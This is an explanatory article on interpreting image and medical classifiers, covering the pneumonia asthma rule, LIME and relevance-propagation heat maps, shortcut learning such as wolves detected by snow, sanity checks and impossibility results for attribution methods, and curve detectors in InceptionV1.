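# Explaining what a neural network classifier has learned: decision rules, feature detectors and human oversight

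## What a trained classifier contains, and what it would mean to explain it

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into breeds of dog, chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, or patients into high risk and low risk. For images, most of the strongest classifiers are deep neural networks, whose rules are learned from labelled examples rather than written by hand. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. These numbers completely determine the network's behaviour, but someone who reads them usually still can't tell why the network puts a given picture in a given class. Research on this problem is called interpretability or explainable AI. It matters most to overseers, the people or bodies that have to check a system's decisions, including its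 operator.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, as *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) recounts, a group of American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The group trained several kinds of model on the same records, including a neural network and a program that searched the records for if-then rules. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) gives examples of the program's rules: if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict survival; if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict death. The program also produced a surprising rule, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

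Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but in the data, asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to effective treatment, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Caruana's later first-person account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), is a little more tentative. In it, he recalls that the project's doctors thought this was probably what had happened, and that they added that asthmatics probably notice trouble with their breathing sooner and seek help faster.

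This kind of error was easy to make because the records covered 14,199 people, all hospital inpatients, so any model trained on them estimated the risk of death given hospital treatment. The project's goal was to use that estimate to decide who should get hospital treatment. Cooper and colleagues recognized the mismatch and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption was very likely false for asthmatics, and relying on it could have meant sending them home.

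The team could read the rule, so they could delete it. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the patient's findings into a probability, had learned the same pattern, and the fix was to change the sign of one weight. The neural network was harder to repair. Caruana and colleagues wrote that if the rule program had found the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". This is a strong inference, but nobody confirmed it by looking inside the network.

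Someone could have tested the network for the asthma pattern by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the two predicted risks. The pattern could also have been fixed, for example by retraining without the asthmatics. But such a test requires someone to suspect asthma first, and the team worried about patterns nobody had thought of. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women, for example, may also have received aggressive treatment and looked safe in the records. The team decided not to use the network on patients and used logistic regression instead. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same data and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had missed.

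The accuracy the group gave up is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues give 0.86 for the network against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and a lead of about 0.02 on the inpatient records. The larger gap somewhat overstates the network's advantage. It comes from a separate set of 2,287 patients, which *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used to predict death, severe complications or admission to intensive care. The logistic regression there scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases but only 0.774 with 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the way it selected its variables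 may explain the drop. The network was the most accurate model, but the rule program's readable rules came close, scoring 0.851 against 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant on 686 test patients.

### A network with one neuron

The 1997 study already called neural networks black boxes because it is difficult to inspect a trained network and see what it has learned. A very small network shows why this is difficult.

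Take a picture of three pixels in a row, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and suppose the task is to spot a bright bar in the middle. One neuron is enough. A neuron multiplies each input by a number, adds up the products and outputs the total. The common type used here outputs zero whenever the total is negative:

h = max(0, −x1 + 2·x2 − x3)

The numbers −1, 2 and −1 are the weights, or parameters, and h is the neuron's activation. The network outputs "bright bar" if h exceeds 0.5 and "no bar" otherwise. For the picture (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), h is −0.1 + 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.5, so the output is "bright bar". For an evenly bright picture, (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), h is 0, so the output is "no bar".

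This network's decision rule, meaning what it in fact does to get from input to class, is to output "bright bar" when the middle pixel exceeds the average of its two neighbours by more than 0.25. The shorter description "the middle pixel is brighter than its neighbours" is easier to remember but wrong. For example, the picture (1.0, 0.9, 0.0) gives h = 0.8 and the output "bright bar", although its left pixel is the brightest.

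Training corrects mistakes like this one. If someone has labelled this last picture "no bar", the activation is too high, so the procedure lowers each weight slightly, in proportion to the pixel it multiplies. With a step of one tenth, the weights become −1.1, 1.91 and −1.0, and h drops to 0.619. A second step gives −1.2, 1.82 and −1.0, and h drops to 0.438, which is below the threshold, so the network now classifies the picture correctly. Real training repeats this correction over thousands or millions of examples, adjusting every weight at once. Nobody chose the weight 1.82, and after two corrections the earlier sentence about the average of the neighbours is no longer quite true.

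Larger networks arrange neurons in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score for each class. Here is a two-layer network for the same task, with three neurons in the first layer:

a = max(0, 0.7·x1 + 1.3·x2 − 1.1·x3)

b = max(0, −0.9·x1 + 0.6·x2 + 0.5·x3)

c = max(0, 1.2·x1 − 0.4·x2 + 0.8·x3)

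score = 0.9·a + 1.4·b − 1.6·c

The output is again "bright bar" if the score exceeds 0.5. For (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) the activations are 1.02, 0.55 and 0, and the score is 1.688. The evenly bright picture gets "no bar". The picture (1.0, 0.9, 0.0), which the original one-neuron network misclassified, also gets "no bar", with a score of 0.339. The bigger network is the better classifier on these three pictures, but its rule can't be stated in a short sentence. It tends to favour a bright middle pixel, but that description isn't enough to predict its output in close cases.

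### Why the exact rule exists and nobody can read it

An exact statement of the second network's rule does exist. For the picture (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) neuron c is off, meaning that its activation is zero, while a and b are on. Wherever that is so, c drops out of the sum and the rest simplifies to

score = −0.63·x1 + 2.01·x2 − 0.29·x3

which looks much like the one-neuron rule. For the picture (0.9, 0.3, 0.8) neurons a and c are on and b is off, and the same algebra gives

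score = −1.29·x1 + 1.81·x2 − 2.27·x3

The right-hand pixel now counts nearly eight times as much as before. Each pattern of on and off neurons has its own linear formula, and the complete rule is a list of these formulas with the conditions under which each applies. Three neurons have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns, so this list would still fit on a page.

Geometry limits how many of the patterns can occur. If the right-hand pixel is held at a fixed brightness, each picture is a point on a plane with axes x1 and x2, and each neuron switches between off and on along a straight line. One line cuts the plane into two regions, and a second line that crosses it makes four. A third line that crosses both at different points passes through three of the four regions and splits each in two, making seven. With only two inputs, three neurons therefore produce at most seven of the eight patterns. The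 reduction is large when a network has many neurons and few inputs. For example, a hundred neurons in one layer cut a plane into at most 5,051 regions. But a photograph supplies tens of thousands of inputs, so the relevant limit is the general one of 2^n patterns for n neurons, which is about 1.3 × 10^30 for a hundred neurons.

Mathematicians of neural networks have known this structure for years, and people still try to exploit it. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, a 2025 paper, gives a linear description of the network for each activation pattern and notes that the number of patterns grows exponentially with neurons and layers. *REALM* (2026) begins from the same regions and merges them into a small number of groups that a person could read. Within each group the network is only approximately linear, and so the reader gets a summary where the full list would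 have been exact. (The pneumonia networks used neurons with a smooth response, which have no sharp off and on. Their exact rule is one long formula, and no easier to take in.)

Real systems are too large for a person to work through the full list. The 1997 pneumonia network had 63 inputs, eight neurons in its middle layer and about 600 weights. The later network had 15,104 weights, and the final model averaged the predictions of ten such networks. AlexNet, an image classifier that can tell a Shih Tzu from a Pomeranian, has over 60 million weights, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* At one weight per second, a person would need almost two years to read them. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told the magazine that claiming some understanding of the network would require some understanding of those 60 million numbers.

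### What counts as an explanation

A faithful explanation describes what the network computed, while a plausible one sounds right to people, whether or not it is faithful. "The middle pixel is brighter than its neighbours" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the one-neuron network. The asthma rule correctly described the rule program's behaviour but was implausible, so the team took it to the doctors and learned how the hospitals had treated asthmatics. If people had judged the explanation method only by how sensible its output looked, it would have scored badly for reporting this rule. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, raised the same worry in Nautilus about explanations that people attach to a network after training. She noted that a complex model can be explained in many ways, and a reader may simply pick the explanation they would like to be correct.

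Explanations also differ in whether they cover one decision or the whole model. The algebra above helps explain one decision, because each picture produces one on/off pattern of neurons and therefore one exact linear formula. But for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that formula has 150,528 coefficients, and it no longer applies once a change in the picture switches any neuron on or off.

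Caruana and colleagues' readable model can be explained at both levels. It adds up one curve per finding, plus a few terms for pairs of findings, and reaches an AUC of 0.857 on the inpatient records, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The whole pneumonia model is 56 graphs, few enough for a doctor to page through. They trained another such model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, but it has over 4,000 terms, too many to page through. They explain its predictions for single patients by sorting the terms by how much each adds to that person's risk. One patient with a predicted probability of 0.93 had been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the previous year. Such an explanation can be complete for the patient and still miss what an overseer most needs to know. For example, if none of the explained patients had asthma, the asthma term would never come up.

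A decision rule also differs from a stated rule, which is a requirement that people write down and the system must respect, such as "A history of asthma must never lower a patient's predicted risk." An overseer can check this rule in the logistic regression by reading one weight. In the network, the overseer can compare outputs for as many pairs of patients as time allows, but learns only about those pairs. Caruana and colleagues list deleting the asthma column from the data as a possible repair, but Caruana's later account rejects it and recommends keeping such variables in a model that people can read and edit. One likely reason is that other columns among the 46 findings, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, carry part of the same information.

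A faithful account of the decision rule is also not enough to judge whether the rule is acceptable. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths should keep the asthma pattern, because asthmatics who receive the usual care do die less often. The same pattern is dangerous in a model that decides who receives that care.

### Three suspected causes

Researchers have proposed several hypotheses for why a trained network is hard to explain when a list of rules is not. Three of them recur in the cases that follow, and more than one could be true of the same network.

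One difficulty is the number of weights and the way they interact. The two models in the 1997 study were similar in length, since the network had about 600 weights and the rule sets had between 192 and 1,040 conditions, with an average of 475. But a doctor can judge a single rule and discard it, although this is slightly idealised because the rules voted and a patient might match several. A single weight can't be judged in this way because its effect depends on all the others. In the three-neuron network, the weight of the right-hand pixel was −0.29 for one picture and −2.27 for another. If number and interaction are the only difficulties, patience and better tools should overcome them, and careful study should be able to explain small pieces of a network.

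Another possibility is that networks rely on features (properties of the input that they track) for which people have no concept. Nautilus recounts a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson of Sussex University let software design an electronic circuit to tell two audio tones apart. After thousands of rounds of trial and selection, the circuit worked almost perfectly and used fewer components than an engineer would have. Some of those components were not connected to the rest, yet the circuit failed when Thompson removed them. They affected their neighbours through faint electromagnetic interference, which engineers normally design out. The same layout failed on another batch of parts. The circuit was not a neural network, but it came from a similar kind of blind search. If image classifiers rely on comparable regularities, an accurate description of what a neuron detects might contain nothing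 that a human overseer would recognise.

The remaining possible explanation is that a network spreads a feature over many neurons, so that no single neuron represents it. In the toy network, neuron a responds to brightness on the left and in the middle, and neuron b to brightness in the middle and on the right. Neither detects a bar, and the bar-like formula appears only in their sum. A stronger version of this idea, the superposition hypothesis, holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by having unrelated features share neurons. If so, combinations of neurons are a better unit to inspect than single neurons.

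## Heat maps: the wolf classifier that used snow and the horse classifier that used a caption

The linear formula that a network applies to one photograph has too many coefficients for anyone to read, but a program can draw them as a picture. A heat map (also called an attribution map or saliency map) is an overlay marking the regions of an image that, by some calculation, drove the classification. Researchers use heat maps largely to look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but that people did not mean the classifier to use. Relying on shortcuts is also commonly called Clever Hans behaviour, a name that the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces to a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. Hans was reading the questioners' faces, and could not answer without seeing them.

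### Wolves in snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a bad classifier on purpose. They hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran these photographs through Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations of one of its early layers. Only the regression, a simple weighted sum of those activations, learned to tell wolves from huskies. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

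The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanation. The classifier got eight right, but it called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the algorithm in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with heat maps and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

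Before seeing the heat maps, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who named the snow rose from 12 to 25. So 17 students distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, and nearly half of the 27 had thought of snow from ten photographs alone, although they listed other guesses too. The experiment had no comparison group. Each student looked at the same pictures twice, and a few might have noticed the snow the second time without the heat maps. A second look probably doesn't account for the whole rise from 12 to 25, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from the heat maps.

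Ribeiro and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They trained a classifier on a standard collection of newsgroup messages to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. The explanations listed words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages split evenly between the two subjects, where guessing would score about 50%, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A second version, trained after many such words were removed, scored lower on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

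### Hiding patches: how LIME works

The explanations in both experiments came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs no access to a classifier's weights. For a photograph, it works in four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and record the classifier's output for every copy.
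3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as more of the picture disappears.
4. Fit a small linear formula that predicts the output from which patches are visible, and highlight the patches with the largest coefficients.

Suppose a photograph of a husky has only four patches (head, body, snow and trees) and the classifier gives it a 0.90 probability of being a wolf. The numbers below are invented, and each hidden patch halves the weight.

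| Hidden patches | Classifier's probability of "wolf" | Weight in the fit | Value from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 1 | 0.91 |
| head | 0.85 | 1/2 | 0.83 |
| body | 0.88 | 1/2 | 0.88 |
| snow | 0.20 | 1/2 | 0.18 |
| trees | 0.86 | 1/2 | 0.86 |
| head and snow | 0.06 | 1/4 | 0.10 |

The formula with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors is

probability ≈ 0.02 + 0.08·head + 0.03·body + 0.73·snow + 0.05·trees

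where each patch counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Snow has by far the largest coefficient, so the heat map highlights the snow. The formula also loses something. Hiding the head lowers the classifier's output by 0.05 when the snow is visible and by 0.14 when it is not, but a linear formula has only one number for the head, and 0.08 is a compromise between the two.

A real photograph has many more patches and needs far more copies. In 2016, explaining one prediction by the Inception network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge two other limits of LIME. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no single patch explains the label, because the tone is everywhere. And if the classifier's output curves sharply near the picture, no linear formula will fit it well, although a program can measure and report the gap between the classifier's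 probabilities and the formula's. To check whether LIME's explanations were faithful, they ran it on text classifiers that used at most ten words per document, so the right answer was known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

### The caption on the horses

The second shortcut remained for years in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on this benchmark. The one that relied on the shortcut was a Fisher-vector model, an older design that is not a neural network. It measures edges in small areas across a picture, summarises them statistically for eight overlapping sections, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other classifier was a deep neural network trained first on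 ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and then on PASCAL pictures.

The Fisher-vector model and the network were about equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 80.45 and 81.60. Average precision is a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks the horse pictures above the rest. The network's heat maps marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher-vector model's maps marked the lower left corner of certain pictures, where there was a small copyright caption. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this caption because they came from the same horse-themed website.

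Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the caption from a horse photograph. The Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the caption onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector model classified the car as a horse. The same model recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them and classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

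Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why the network did not rely on the caption as the Fisher-vector model did. First, the Fisher-vector model's eight sections make it easy for its linear classifier to put weight on one fixed corner of the image. Second, the network had already been trained on many images of horse-like animals, because ImageNet has classes for zebras and for sorrels, which are reddish-brown horses.

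But the deep network had its own shortcut for aeroplanes. It accepts only square pictures, so the program that prepared the photographs filled the empty strips at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane photographs the border is usually plain sky, and the network had learned to treat smooth strips as evidence for an aeroplane. Researchers who looked through heat maps for all 20 classes had missed this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by automating the search. Their program computed a heat map for every photograph in a class, shrank the maps to 20 by 20 cells and grouped similar maps, so that a person had to look at only a few groups. For the Fisher-vector model's horses, the groups were horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, captions on upright pictures, and captions on wide pictures.

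To test the aeroplane shortcut, they filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score more than any other filling, and a sky-blue filling lowered it much less. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain sky-like strips raised the aeroplane score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves.

In all of these cases the heat map led the researchers to suspect a pattern, and the edited pictures confirmed it. Heat maps fill a gap in the pneumonia project, whose team could test the neural network only for patterns that someone already suspected.

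### Dividing up the score: relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the score for a class and divides it among the neurons of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs in the same way, and so on back to the pixels.

In the three-neuron network that detects a bright bar, the picture (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) gets a score of 1.688. Neuron a contributes 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918 of this, neuron b contributes 1.4 × 0.55 = 0.77, and neuron c, which is off, contributes nothing. Neuron a's activation of 1.02 is the sum of 0.07 from the left pixel, 1.17 from the middle pixel and −0.22 from the right pixel, so these pixels receive 0.07/1.02, 1.17/1.02 and −0.22/1.02 of its 0.918. Neuron b's contribution is divided in the same way. Adding the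 shares from both neurons gives −0.063 for the left pixel, 1.809 for the middle and −0.058 for the right. These totals add up to 1.688, and they are exactly the terms of the linear formula that holds for this picture, −0.63·x1 + 2.01·x2 − 0.29·x3.

On large networks this basic rule gives noisy maps, so researchers often handle positive and negative contributions separately. One common variant passes on only the positive contributions. For the same picture it gives 0.052, 1.516 and 0.120. The total is still 1.688, but the right pixel's value has changed from negative to positive. The map now shows that pixel as evidence for a bar, although brightening it would lower the score. The variant's maps are clean partly because it discards information about what the network computed.

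A gradient map shows how fast the score changes as each pixel gets brighter, which here is (−0.63, 2.01, −0.29), whereas relevance propagation divides the score itself among the pixels. Several popular methods modify the gradient. *Integrated Gradients* averages it along a path from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by how much that pixel changed. *Guided Backprop* sets negative values to zero as it computes the gradient backwards through the layers, which gives crisp outlines.

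*Grad-CAM* (2016), by Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues, introduced a method of the same name that works on a coarser scale. In most image networks, each feature detector in the later layers scans the whole picture and produces a grid of activations, one for each position. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and gives each detector a weight, which is how much the class score rises on average when the detector's activations rise. It multiplies each grid by its detector's weight, adds up the grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the photograph. For example, a layer might have two detectors with grids of two by two cells. The first has activations of 3 at the bottom left, 1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, with a weight of 0.5. The second has activations of 2 at the top left, 1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, with a weight of −0.4. The totals are 1.5 at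 the bottom left, 0.1 at the bottom right, and −0.8, which becomes zero, at the top left, so the map is brightest at the bottom left.

All these maps show which parts of a picture the classifier used, but not what it detected there. The wolf classifier responded to snow or to any light background at the bottom of the picture. A map that highlights the ground around a husky fits "snow", "white", "bright" and "smooth" equally well, and the students supplied the word "snow" themselves. Likewise, the maps of the horse pictures don't show whether the Fisher-vector model relied on that particular caption or would have responded the same way to any small, sharp-edged text in the corner. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers use other tools, such as feature visualisation, which builds an image that makes a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible.

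### Do the maps depend on the network at all?

An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a photograph, also produces pictures that look like explanations. A viewer who knows that the network answered "bird" may well find an outline of the bird convincing, although the edge detector has no connection to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests to tell such pictures from real explanations.

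The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer until every weight is random. A heat map that explains the trained network should change a great deal. The paper applies the test to a version of Inception trained on ImageNet and to small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and measures how similar the maps are before and after. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map.

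Randomising just the top layers scrambled which pixels Integrated Gradients counted for and against the class, but the bird remained visible in the map. The method multiplies gradients by the pixel values, so the photograph shows through whatever the network does. Someone judging the map by eye would not notice that the network no longer worked.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised the labels of more than 95% of its training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero for this network, much as an edge detector would.

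Relevance propagation soon proved to have a similar problem. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, including relevance propagation and Guided Backprop. For every method except DeepLIFT, it found that the maps did not depend on the weights of the later layers. This is a serious flaw, because the later layers decide between classes. The horse finding still holds, since the Fisher-vector model is not a layered network of this kind and the edited pictures confirmed the result without a heat map. But this flaw weakens maps of deep networks as evidence when nobody has run such edits.

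Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the randomisation test itself can mislead because of the pictures used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map may mark the digit for both a trained network and a random one, and still be right for the trained one. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from the obvious one. In one task, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first determined the label. The trained network's maps marked the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both objects. This was true for both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient, so both methods passed on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the model, but they object that the test, when done carefully, may be too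 easy to pass to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. First, the test rewards noise, because a method that returns random speckles gives unrelated maps before and after the weights change and so scores as well as possible. Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact at first. If these layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, nothing above them can make the score depend on the lake, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the change. Binder and colleagues also tested maps by blurring parts of the picture and checking whether the network's output fell as the map predicted. Guided Backprop and relevance propagation did clearly better on this test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, nearly reversing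 the earlier ranking.

Five of the six people who wrote this reply had also worked on the horse study, which relied on relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the method. Their point about noise still holds, because it follows from the formula for the similarity measure. Their point about the lower layers covers only part of the evidence, because Adebayo and colleagues went on to randomise all the layers and the Guided Backprop maps still hardly changed. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of how methods of this family can produce readable maps that do well in tests that hide parts of the picture, yet barely react to random weights.

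Recent papers still use the randomisation test but rely on it less. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as one diagnostic among several and cites its known weaknesses. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised with a comparison of how two maps rank the pixels. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random instead of starting from the top, and adds a test that shuffles the input's pixels.

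Whether a heat map passes a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a classifier with a built-in heat map. After the classifier's weights were randomised, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means identical up to scale, so it seemed to fail the test. But the ranking of the patches had broken down, with only 10.9% of the top tenth the same as before, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity does not detect this when a map is smooth. For example, the maps (0.24, 0.26, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25) have a cosine similarity above 0.998, although the most important patch in one is the least important in the other.

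Another way to test faithfulness is an insertion curve. A program starts with a blurred picture, restores its regions in the map's order of importance, and plots the classifier's output, which should rise quickly if the map is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes this test among its checks. It calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand. Attackers can also manipulate heat maps deliberately, and Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier demonstrations of this.

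### What attribution scores cannot establish

The tests above compare particular methods on particular networks, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores it assigns to the pixels add up to the difference between the network's output for this picture and its average output for some baseline, such as an all-black picture. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel's score depends only on that pixel's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, another widely used method.

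Suppose an overseer sees only the attribution scores and wants to know which of two descriptions fits a network near a certain picture, for example whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the output. Any decision rule has one worst-case success rate for networks that fit the first description and another for networks that fit the second. According to the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, so no rule has a higher total than a coin toss, which has a success rate of 0.5 for each.

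One pixel is enough to see why. Let its brightness be 0.5 and let the baseline be black, 0. Completeness then fixes its score as the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0. Consider three models whose output is 0 at black:

- The first model's output always equals the brightness, so it rises through 0.5.
- The second model's output climbs to 0.6 at brightness 0.4 and then falls, passing 0.5 at brightness 0.5.
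- The third model's output climbs to 0.5 at brightness 0.4 and stays there.

All three give the pixel a score of 0.5, yet brightening it raises the first's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. A pixel can also score zero when the output is sensitive to it, for example if the output drops to −0.1 at brightness 0.4 and climbs to 0.1 at brightness 0.6. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a caption's zero score that the classifier ignores the caption.

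The theorem has two conditions. First, the pixel must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the overseer is asking about, as a black picture usually does. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the picture with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them. The plain gradient is not a complete method, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it answers such questions correctly for small enough changes.

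A worst case might be rare in practice, so they also ran experiments, with ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. The gradient and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. Each image test covered ten individual pixels, and a pixel is much smaller than a patch of snow. The image results are therefore weak evidence against using a heat map to find a suspicious region, and stronger evidence against using a pixel's score to predict what would happen if that pixel changed.

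Their alternative is to change the input many times and watch the output. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of the models sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this on a much smaller scale when they cut out the caption.

### Do the maps help people predict a model?

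Ribeiro and colleagues asked students whether they trusted a classifier. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues used a more demanding test, whether people who had seen heat maps could predict a classifier's answers on new pictures. They recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each to a single condition. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, with or without heat maps, and then guessed its answers on seven new pictures without maps. One control group saw maps that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any overlay made people pay more attention.

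The first task repeated the husky and wolf problem with a similar biased classifier. The classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so participants couldn't predict its answers just by telling wolves from huskies. Without maps, participants predicted its answers correctly 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time in the three rounds. Those shown Grad-CAM maps were correct 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time. Two other methods also improved accuracy significantly, while the irrelevant maps lowered it slightly. This is better evidence than the original experiment because each condition had different participants and the task measured accuracy instead of trust.

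The maps also helped on a second task, telling two families of plants apart by their leaves, but they helped less and the best methods were different. Participants with plain gradient maps predicted the classifier's answers 83.2%, 88.7% and 82.4% of the time, compared with 70.1%, 76.8% and 78.6% for participants without maps. The plain gradient had been among the least useful methods for the wolves. Grad-CAM, which had clearly been the best method for the wolves, gave no significant advantage on the leaves.

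The third task used a strong ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants without maps were right about 60% of the time, and those shown maps from any of the six methods did about as well or slightly worse.

Colin and colleagues found that their results fit one explanation, which is that heat maps help people less when the highlighted regions look similar in the two classes. For the foxes, the maps marked much the same parts of both animals, and a participant who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, their width or something else. The wolf result agrees with this explanation, because snow and grass look so different that knowing where to look was nearly enough. The visual complexity of the maps did not account for the failure on the foxes. Nor were the most useful methods the ones that scored best on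 a standard test of faithfulness, which removes the most important pixels first and measures how far the output falls. If anything, methods that scored higher were less useful. The explanation based on similarity rests on correlations across three tasks, and the failure itself was found on a single pair of fox species.

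## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: how one learned feature was examined

To find out what a classifier detected in the regions a heat map marks, researchers examine the network's neurons. They have done this most thoroughly for InceptionV1 (or GoogLeNet), which Google researchers built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. According to the online journal Distill, which published much of the work, the network has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study one by one. *Feature Visualization* (2017) included pictures of what every neuron responds to. From 2018, Chris Olah, later joined by Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and others at OpenAI, traced how the neurons connect.

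Like the detectors that Grad-CAM uses, each of these neurons scans the whole picture and produces a grid of activations. The group studied neuron 3b:379 in the most detail. It is number 379 in mixed3b, the network's fifth layer, and it responds to curves at one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Nine other neurons in the same layer respond to curves at other orientations. The training labels are names of objects, not curves, and the detectors appeared because they helped the network predict those names.

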